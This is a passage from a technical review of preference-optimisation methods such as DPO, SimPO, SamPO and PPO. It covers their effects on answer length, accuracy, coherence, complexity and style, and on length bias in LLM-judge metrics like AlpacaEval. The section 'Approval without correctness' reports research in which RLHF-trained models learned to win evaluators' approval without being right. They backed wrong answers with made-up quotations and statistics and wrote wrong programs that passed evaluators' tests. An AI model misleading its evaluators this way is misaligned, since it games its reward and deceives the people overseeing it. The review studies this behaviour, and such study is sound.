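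A simpler option is length-normalised DPO, which divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in the answer. Lu and colleagues tried a version that then multiplies the result by the average length of the two answers, to keep the rewards at their usual scale. On average, the sum over SamPO's randomly sampled tokens equals the per-token mean times the length of the shorter answer, so the two methods differ mainly in scale and sampling noise. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because it preserves some of the variation between tokens, and it did better in their tests.

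Neither method makes the policy neutral about length. If the average log-ratio is 0.01 in both answers, each method scores them equally, even though the long answer has become 7.4 times as likely and the short one only 2.7 times. The loss no longer reflects the policy's larger shift towards the long answer, so it does nothing to reverse it. If annotators prefer longer answers, the policy can also learn that preference from the labels under either method.

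### SimPO and the missing reference policy

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, go further and remove the reference policy. Their reward is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, multiplied by a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \ln \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right].$$

The margin γ sets the minimum amount by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. Here β only scales the reward and isn't a KL penalty, so its usual values of 2.0 to 2.5 can't be compared with the 0.1 common in DPO. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy close to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to do this, and found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small.

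They made the change because a model generates text from its own probabilities, without using a reference policy. A high implicit reward means only that an answer has become more likely than it was. Among the training pairs that DPO ranked correctly, almost half of the preferred answers still had a lower average log-probability than the rejected ones.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens matters more in SimPO than in DPO. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −0.5, so that a 200-token answer totals −100 and a 100-token answer totals −50. If SimPO used these totals, the longer answer could score higher only if its average rose above −0.25, which would force the model to inflate the probabilities of long text. DPO mostly avoids this problem because it subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, which is also lower for longer answers. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging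 from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

"SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward" also reports the correlation between answer length and average log-probability on held-out data, which was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Although DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO, its answers were about the same length or slightly shorter, so the correlation is a poor guide to how much a model will write.

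### Length and quality compared

Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with each method. The quality measures below are the average score on the same five benchmarks and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Length is the average number of tokens per answer.

| Method | Tulu 2 length | Tulu 2 benchmarks | Tulu 2 win rate | Llama 3 8B length | Llama 3 8B benchmarks | Llama 3 8B win rate |
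|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 | 49.7 | 10.0% | 421 | 61.1 | 22.9% |
| DPO | 372 | 52.8 | 15.0% | 422 | 62.8 | 23.2% |
| R-DPO | 250 | 52.6 | 13.4% | 377 | 61.8 | 27.4% |
| Length-normalised DPO | 283 | 52.4 | 14.5% | – | – | – |
| SamPO | 339 | 53.0 | 17.6% | 375 | 64.2 | 32.0% |
| SimPO | 336 | 50.5 | 7.8% | 375 | 64.1 | 31.3% |

DPO made Tulu 2's answers 42% longer but left the length of Llama 3's unchanged. The researchers think this is because Meta had already trained Llama 3 with both reinforcement learning from human feedback and DPO. R-DPO shortened Tulu 2's answers the most and lowered benchmark scores only slightly. SamPO had the highest win rates, but it still made Tulu 2's answers 29% longer than the starting model's.

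SimPO did badly on one model and well on the other, possibly because of the training settings more than the method itself. Lu and colleagues kept almost all the settings the same for every method, whereas Meng and colleagues found that careful tuning was crucial for each one. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, compared with 41.1% for R-DPO and 40.3% for DPO. Average answer length fell slightly, from 1,899 characters to 1,825 with SimPO and 1,837 with DPO.

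DPO's win rate on the same starting model was 17 points higher in one paper than in the other, while DPO and SimPO differed by only 4 points in Meng and colleagues' tests. One likely reason for the larger gap is that Meng and colleagues had Llama 3 write its own training answers and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The source of the preference pairs may matter more than the variant of DPO.

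The methods were even less consistent on Park and colleagues' two datasets. Lu and colleagues again used Pythia 2.8B and had GPT-4 compare each policy with the SFT model on 256 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

| Method | Dialogue length | Dialogue win rate | Summary length | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 250 | 74.5% | 54 | 61.0% |
| R-DPO | 246 | 69.0% | 47 | 58.1% |
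| SamPO | 113 | 82.8% | 70 | 65.7% |
| SimPO | 15 | 78.9% | 32 | 33.3% |

R-DPO barely shortened the dialogue answers, although Park and colleagues had used it with the same model and data to bring answers close to the SFT model's length. The most likely reason for the different results is the strength of the penalty. SamPO's dialogue answers were less than half as long as DPO's, but its summaries were longer.

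SimPO's dialogue answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, and SimPO's whole reply was "Sure!" GPT-4 still judged SimPO's answers better than the SFT model's 79% of the time, so a judge that usually favours longer answers can also reward answers that leave out necessary content.

The best evidence that SamPO improves quality is a human evaluation by Lu and colleagues, who trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference pairs and asked 30 annotators whether its answers were acceptable. On average across reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play, the annotators accepted 70.0% of the SFT model's answers, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO. The biggest gain was in reasoning, where SamPO scored 10 percentage points higher than DPO. The comparison doesn't include answer length, so it can't show whether shorter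 answers explain SamPO's advantage.

### Evidence from newer models

DPO still lengthens answers in 2026. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained newer models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators chose the longer one 73% of the time. The table gives the average answer length in tokens for 300 new prompts.

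| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 344 |

DPO lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens, the larger one's by 68 and those of a third model, Mistral-7B, by 82. These increases of 22–33% are much smaller than the doubling that Park and colleagues found, even though MultiPref's annotators clearly favoured longer answers. The preference for length in the labels is evidently a poor predictor of how much longer a policy's answers will become. The comparison may understate the effect, though, because Ferrara and colleagues cut answers off at 512 tokens.

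SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on both models, and the difference was clear on the smaller one. If summing were the main cause of the extra length, SamPO should have removed most of it. Because the labels favour length so strongly, the policy seems more likely to have learned the preference for length from the data.

The researchers also checked how well the smaller model's implicit reward predicted annotators' choices on new pairs. After DPO, it was right 64% of the time when the answers differed greatly in length, but only 52% of the time when they were similar in length. The model had learned to favour longer answers and almost nothing else that helped predict the annotators' choices, much like the WebGPT reward model in the PPO experiments.

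With α at 0.005, R-DPO removed 77–89% of the added length, but its implicit reward now leaned too far towards the shorter answer, so it was right on only 47% of the pairs with a large difference in length. With α at 0.02, answers fell to 138 tokens, less than half the reference policy's length, and a separate reward model scored them below the reference policy's.

BA-DPO adds a term to the loss, much as R-DPO does, but learns the size of the term during training. The term represents how strongly annotators favour the longer answer, and applies only when one answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other. BA-DPO removed about half of the added length and most of the gap in accuracy, at about the same KL divergence as DPO. The similar KL divergence supports Park and colleagues' finding that length and distance from the reference policy can change separately. It is unclear whether half is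 the right amount to remove, because some of the longer answers may have been better.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The paper uses preference pairs to teach a model the contents of articles, and with too much training the model stopped ending its answers properly. It typically answered near the beginning and then repeated an explanatory sentence until it reached the length limit, in one case 23 times. The paper attributes this to the problem Park and colleagues described, in which the model moves to answer lengths that its training data never covered.

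It is harder to establish which variants developers use, because the evidence comes from researchers comparing algorithms, and a method can be a common baseline without being common in released models. *MDPO* (2025) calls SimPO one of the most popular preference optimisation methods, and Afanasyev and Iov chose DPO and SimPO as the baselines for their own method. Ferrara and colleagues treat R-DPO and SamPO as the standard corrections for length.

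In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) released a small mathematical model trained with length-normalised DPO on preference pairs published with the open model Olmo 3. They averaged the reward over tokens so that the loss would favour neither short nor long answers, and set β to 5. For a 5,000-token solution, this is equivalent to using an ordinary summed reward with β set to 0.001, so the policy can move much further from the reference on long answers than on short ones.

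Benchmark results from Prignano and colleagues suggest that the solutions got longer anyway. When the model had a limit of about 64,000 tokens, this training lowered its scores on four of seven mathematics benchmarks. With a limit of about 128,000 tokens, it raised all seven, by between 4 and 9 points. Before the training, doubling the limit had made little difference. The most natural explanation is that many of the new solutions were too long to finish within the lower limit, although the two sets of tests also differed in how many solutions the model generated at once.

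## What happens to correctness, coherence, complexity and style

Most of the experiments so far measured length and win rates, which can't show whether preference optimisation makes answers more accurate or easier to follow. The HelpSteer2 models are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained one with PPO and another with DPO, both from the same SFT model. Average answer length hardly changed, so other differences between the models are unlikely to be side effects of longer answers.

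### PPO and DPO from the same SFT model

The starting point was Llama 3 70B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on about 100,000 conversations, most of them written by other models. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the HelpSteer2 ratings and combined three of its five predicted scores:

$$r = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

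This is the weighted sum mentioned earlier. It leaves out verbosity and complexity, so it does not directly reward or penalise longer or more technical answers. The researchers used different weights to test the same reward model on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners. The best weights there included 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity.

The first round of DPO used pairs ranked by helpfulness alone. In the second round, the DPO model wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts and was trained on the best and worst according to the weighted sum.

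| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9% | 39.6% | 1,514 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.632 | 30.7% | 41.8% | 1,532 |
| DPO, second round | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2% | 42.5% | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2% | 39.9% | 1,497 |

GPT-4 Turbo grades MT Bench answers from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA's 817 questions test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates on fairly simple requests. The Arena Hard figures are win rates on 500 difficult requests, over half of them about programming.

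PPO raised the MT Bench score and lowered the TruthfulQA score. DPO raised both but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The direction of change therefore depends on both the benchmark and the method, though several of these differences are too small to be reliable. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates have standard errors of about 1.4 points, so DPO's loss of 2.2 points and PPO's gain of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. DPO's gain on Arena Hard is also within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues explain that PPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 because simple requests mostly test style, which may be true, but a gain of 0.3 points is too small to need an explanation.

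The MT Bench scores were published without error estimates, and there is reason to think they are slightly too high, because the researchers used MT Bench to help choose which saved version of each model to keep. They evaluated PPO every 4 steps for 64 steps, and the best of 16 noisy scores tends to overstate how good the chosen model is.

The TruthfulQA results are more reliable. With 817 questions, the standard error of each score is at most 0.017, and comparisons between models are more precise than this suggests because all the models answered the same questions. The 0.040 fall with PPO is probably a real difference between this pair of models. But Wang and colleagues report only one result per method, so another PPO run might have given a smaller fall or none.

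Length may have stayed the same because the reward had no term for verbosity and the HelpSteer2 annotators barely considered verbosity. Other possible reasons are that PPO ran for only 64 steps and that the SFT model's answers were already long. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The SFT data had a much larger effect than either kind of preference training. When the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on OpenAssistant conversations instead, its answers averaged 676 characters, less than half as long. That model scored 6.75 on MT Bench and 0.514 on TruthfulQA.

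### What the TruthfulQA scores measure

Wang and colleagues used a version of TruthfulQA that measures the probability a model assigns to prepared answers and doesn't check what the model writes. Each question has four or five prepared answers, and the score is the true answers' share of their combined probability. If the true answers have a total probability of 0.03 and the false ones 0.02, the score is 0.6. A model's score could therefore fall even if it still writes the same true answers as before, because the prepared answers are a small part of everything it might write.

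Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO lowered the score because HelpSteer2 contains few multiple-choice prompts, so the policy drifted and became worse at them. But DPO used the same prompts and raised the score, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

They attribute DPO's gain to the close link between helpfulness and correctness in the ratings, so the preferred answer in a pair is usually the more accurate one. This explanation is also incomplete, because the PPO reward came from the same ratings and correctness had the largest weight in it.

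A more important difference may be that DPO compares given answers, much as the test does, while PPO learns only from the policy's own samples. If the policy would almost never write a certain false statement, PPO cannot directly make it less likely, and its probability can drift as other things change. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require checking the facts in answers the two models write themselves.

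Wang and colleagues compare PPO's fall with an earlier result from *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024). Li and colleagues trained four models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons, using SFT first and then applying PPO and DPO separately to the resulting models. Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% relative to the models before any of this training. Most of the fall came from SFT, so the figure mainly reflects imitation of the preferred answers and is weaker evidence about PPO than it seems.

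### Approval without correctness

Testing whether preference training makes answers more accurate requires tasks with known solutions and people who judge the answers without seeing those solutions. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set up two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, an average of 34 per problem. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task and then trained it further with PPO.

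The researchers used three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgments of answers and arguments from that task, and another on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers to their own prompts. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated hurried evaluators with a rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators' judgments correlated with this rule (0.59) nearly as well as with one another (0.63), and better than with actual correctness (0.49).

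The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which model wrote them, and earned more for correct judgments. The table shows how the results changed after PPO. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepts as correct.

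| Reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' correctness barely changed. Each extra approval lowers the evaluators' error rate if the answer is correct and raises it if the answer is wrong. In the programming run, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs.

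Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the increase can't be due to PPO fixing the obvious mistakes and leaving the subtle ones. A few gullible evaluators don't explain it either, because the error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading runs and for 90% in the programming run, although the programming result is barely significant with only 10 people.

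After PPO, the arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and the invented evidence more believable. In one case, the model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator accepted it because of the statistics. Wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even when they failed most of the original ones. This fits the finding that crowdworkers overlook many confidently stated errors, but here training made the errors harder to spot.

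Wen and colleagues also repeated PPO with an oracle reward, which a model earned only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than with the original rewards. On the reading task, the arguments became less convincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. So PPO could make these models more accurate, and it failed to do so in the main runs because of what the rewards measured. These results cover 160 of the 250 questions.

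Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so evaluators in the reading task had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With an hour per question, they might have caught most of the errors. But people who compare answers for preference data are often in a hurry too, and a developer who relied on such judgments would have thought that all three models had improved. The experiment also doesn't separate the possible effects of persuasive wording, greater length and more detail on the evaluators.

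### More reliable answers, few new solutions

Preference training can still improve correctness when the training signal reflects it. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to reason in a formal language that a program can check, first with SFT and then with DPO. With 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. With 27 billion parameters, the DPO version alone solved 7, and the SFT version alone solved none.

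DPO mostly made the models more consistent. On 180 problems held back from training, the smaller model's average accuracy was 58.5% before DPO and 58.6% after. The share of problems it solved on all four attempts rose from 40.9% to 41.9%, while the share it solved at least once fell from 71.5% to 69.9%. These differences amount to two or three problems, but the pattern fits the reweighting formula, which can't add solutions that the reference policy never produces.

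### Coherence

Few studies measure coherence separately before and after preference training. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*. They trained models to rewrite people's explanations of bad events in a healthier way. For example, "This failure proves I'm worthless" might become "This was a tough situation, not a reflection of my abilities".

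The researchers sampled several rewrites of each text and had a language model rate them from 1 to 5 on four attributes. They averaged the four ratings and kept the best and worst rewrites as a preference pair. Then they trained DeepSeek-R1-8B with the same data and settings in two ways, using SFT to imitate the preferred rewrites and DPO to learn from both rewrites in each pair. The last column below, calculated from the published ratings, shows the share of the distance to a perfect 5 that DPO covered.

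| Attribute | Before | Change with SFT | Change with DPO | Share of possible gain, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthier explanation | 4.15 | +0.08 | +0.50 | 59% |
| Less catastrophising | 3.90 | +0.12 | +0.32 | 29% |
| Constructive coping | 3.51 | +0.15 | +0.70 | 47% |
| Coherence | 4.73 | −0.19 | +0.08 | 31% |

SFT made the rewrites less coherent, while DPO made them slightly more coherent. The three task-specific attributes improved much more in absolute terms, but coherence was already near the top of the scale. As a share of the possible improvement, coherence improved about as much as catastrophising did. Results for the separate rewriting tasks, averaged over two models, are consistent with this. Coherence rose by 0.21 on the task where it started at 4.71, and by only 0.03 on the two tasks where it started at 4.96.

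Coherence also made up a quarter of the score that decided which rewrite was preferred. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can raise coherence a little when the preferences reward it, but not what would happen to coherence if annotators chose for other reasons.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to DPO's reference policy, but DPO's use of rejected answers may be just as important. SFT copies everything in a preferred answer, including its faults, while DPO learns from how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with toxicity. About 5.7% of the preferred answers in their data were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the preferred answers made the models slightly more toxic, and PPO or DPO then reduced the toxicity. Running DPO on the rewriting task with a much weaker KL penalty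 would help show which explanation is right.

In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, an expert preferred the DPO version 84 times, which is some independent evidence that the rewrites got better overall. The coherence result depends on ratings by a language model. These agreed well with human ratings on rewrites of widely varying quality, but a difference of 0.08 near the top of the scale is harder to detect.

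A rating from one automatic judge can also be misleading. *AD4EDU* (2026) compares SFT and DPO models that write audio descriptions of university lectures. A judge with a scoring rubric gave the DPO model 6.32 and the SFT model 5.37, but the DPO model did not lead on any of the paper's other measures, and neither model clearly won in direct comparisons.

### Complexity

Few studies directly measure linguistic complexity before and after preference optimisation. HelpSteer defines complexity clearly, and the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained predicts it, but they do not report it for the trained models. Annotators or the reward model could cheaply rate the complexity of the SFT, DPO and PPO models' answers to the same prompts.

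People in the annotation studies rated more complex answers slightly higher, which is a weak reason to expect preference optimisation to increase complexity. This prediction could fail for a model whose answers are already as technical as most readers want.

The evidence is better for computer programs, where researchers often measure cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code. Wen and colleagues found that the wrong programs their model wrote after PPO had higher cyclomatic complexity and fewer helper functions, which made them harder for evaluators to follow. The reward depended only on passing two tests, so it did not favour readable code. By contrast, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) used simplicity as a training target, and SFT followed by DPO generally led to less complex code among the programs that worked. Preference training can evidently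 raise or lower this kind of complexity, but neither result is good evidence about the vocabulary and sentence structure of ordinary answers.

Some papers use "complexity" to mean something else. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, report that complexity rises during SFT and DPO, but they mean the number of dimensions a model's internal activations occupy. A model could become more complex in this sense and still write for the same readers.

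### Style

Many studies of style compare a base model, which has learned only from raw text, with a finished chatbot, so they can't separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) has this problem. It compares how often 24 features, such as headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in the output of 13 models and in human-written text. On average, the models used headings about 169 times as often as the human texts did, and semicolons only 3% as often. The sample also included base versions of four of the models. The figures below are averages over the features, where 1 means as often as in human text.

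| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not worsen the distortion of style, but the data don't support such a strong conclusion. Three of the four averages more than doubled, and the test had little chance of detecting a change because a single feature can dominate the average. The instruction-tuned OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human texts, which accounts for roughly 87 of its average of 104.6. Even a significant difference could have come from SFT rather than preference optimisation.

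The base version of Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" more often than any other model tested, at about 178 times the human rate. At least one supposed mark of preference training can therefore appear in a model that has had none.

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the training stages by comparing four versions of the open model OLMo 32B, saved after initial training, after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Each version continued the same human-written short stories from the same points. The table gives the results for 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*.

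| Writer | Unevenness of topic shifts | Variation in style between stories | Distance from human style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 | – |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| After final stage | 0.081 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The first measure is high when a story stays on one subject for a while and then jumps to another, and low when it moves in steps of similar size. The second compares how much style varies from one story to the next, with the variation among human authors set to 1. The researchers calculated the style measures from embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent each text's style.

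The largest change in style came between the base model and SFT, but it may partly reflect a difference in prompts. The base model received only the unfinished story, whereas the later versions were instructed to continue it. From SFT to DPO, where both versions received the instruction, variation in style between stories fell by 42%, from 0.84 to 0.49, and the stories moved further from the human ones. The final stage changed almost nothing.

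DPO also made the model's continuations of the same story more alike. Variation among five sampled continuations of each story roughly halved between SFT and DPO. This drop can't be explained by a single model naturally varying less than hundreds of different authors. The result also held for continuations with the same number of sentences, so it isn't a by-product of length.

By the end of training, the stories had also become emotionally flatter. Sentences expressing conflict made up 7.5% of the text, compared with about 20% in the human stories and 47% in the base model's. Neutral sentences made up 45%, compared with 29% in the human stories.

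This is good evidence that the DPO stage narrowed the style of one model's fiction. It doesn't show that annotators prefer bland prose, because optimising almost any reward concentrates probability on fewer kinds of answer. In the earlier example with long and short answers, lowering β to 0.25 cut the variance in length by more than half. The researchers had no detailed breakdown of the training data and could not say which part was responsible. They also didn't ask readers whether they noticed any difference between the versions or found the later ones duller.

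## How automatic metrics register longer answers

Most of the win rates in the earlier sections come from LLM judges. If a judge favours longer answers, a policy can win more often just by writing more, and readers can't tell from the win rate that length is the reason. AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind several of those figures, has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

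Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much a model's win rate depends on the length of its answers. The baseline model has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore moved the same model's score by 41 points.

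The detailed answers may have been better, so this does not yet prove a length bias. A win rate combines the effects of content and length on the judge, and the main disagreement about these metrics is how to separate the two.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\lambda_m \tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

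Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the terms add up to the log-odds of winning.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline.

The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, divided by the standard deviation $s$ of that difference. The tanh function flattens out as the difference grows. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and never more than 1, so an answer can't gain more than $\lambda_m$ from its length.

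The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks, such as programming, than at others. A joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard estimates the difficulty $d_x$ of each instruction.

Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the remaining prediction over all the instructions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of winning on one instruction, a log-odds of 0.405. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $\lambda_m$ is 0.53, length contributes 0.40 to the log-odds. Removing that leaves 0.005, or a 50.1% chance of winning, so almost all of the lead came from length.

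The regression estimates $\lambda_m$ for each model separately, by comparing instructions where the model's answer is much longer than the baseline's with instructions where it isn't. This estimate is correlational, so if a model writes most about the subjects it knows best, the length term will absorb some of the benefit of its knowledge. If its answers are longer by about the same amount on every instruction, the length term hardly varies, and the regression can't distinguish it from the model term.

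### Effects on gameability and rankings

Dubois and colleagues gave several models the same concise and detailed instructions. The table shows the resulting win rates.

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
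| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |

Gameability, measured as the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the average, fell from 25% to 10%. The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but the older GPT-4 still gained 12 points between the concise and detailed prompts. Either the correction was incomplete or the detailed answers were better.

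The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's user votes from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though with so few models this could still be chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena did not adjust its ranking for length at the time, so the closer agreement suggests that AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, favoured length more than the voters did. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers had originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference on the data they analysed. Developers then found that they could raise their scores by lengthening answers, far more than human preferences would justify.

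Some of the biggest changes on the leaderboard involved preference-trained models. An open model from Snorkel that was trained with DPO and used best-of-16 averaged 2,616 characters per answer. Its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it dropped eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters and climbed 20 places.

A developer can still cheat by making answers shorter. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, keeping only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. A regression without safeguards attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published version penalises large values of $\lambda_m$, which reduced the predicted win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

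### When the two win rates disagree

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) reports both win rates for several preference optimisation methods, all starting from Llama 3 8B. KTO and CPO, two alternatives to DPO, ranked in opposite orders on the two win rates.

| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.4% | 38.0% | 1,989 |
| KTO | 33.2% | 35.6% | 1,876 |
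| CPO | 34.9% | 31.9% | 2,155 |
| SimPO | 41.2% | 48.0% | 1,730 |

KTO and CPO also swapped places when Llama 3 70B was the judge. In a longer training run, adding length normalisation to DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3%, but the raw win rate only from 42.3% to 42.4%. Answers became about 10% shorter. The shorter answers therefore won about as often as the old ones, which the length-controlled metric counts as an improvement. Neither win rate shows whether the model dropped padding, or left out useful details but improved in some other way.

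### The objection that information takes space

A complete answer is often longer because it contains more information, so holding length fixed can remove a real benefit. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which divides an answer's quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

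In one test of this idea, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Length alone evidently did not determine GPT-4's preferences. Conditional entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, though, because irrelevant content can also be unpredictable.

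Hu and colleagues propose comparing answers of similar length instead of correcting for length afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction. GPT-4 wrote one of up to 200 words, one of 200–400, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a 350-word answer with the 200–400-word reference. This avoids estimating which answer the judge would have preferred at equal length, but the match is loose, since a 20-word answer can be matched with one of 190 words. Asking GPT-4 for a particular length may also make it pad a reference or cut something important.

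They then collected human judgments of GPT-4's answers under three instructions. The third, "Quality Enhancement", asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
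| Quality Enhancement | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues cite the large gaps between the first and third columns of figures as evidence against the length-controlled win rate. That comparison is unfair because people judged answers of different lengths, while the metric estimates the result at equal length. It is fairer to compare the metric with people's choices when the reference answer was matched for length. The gap then shrinks from 24 points to 6 for concise answers, and from 7 to 2 for detailed ones.

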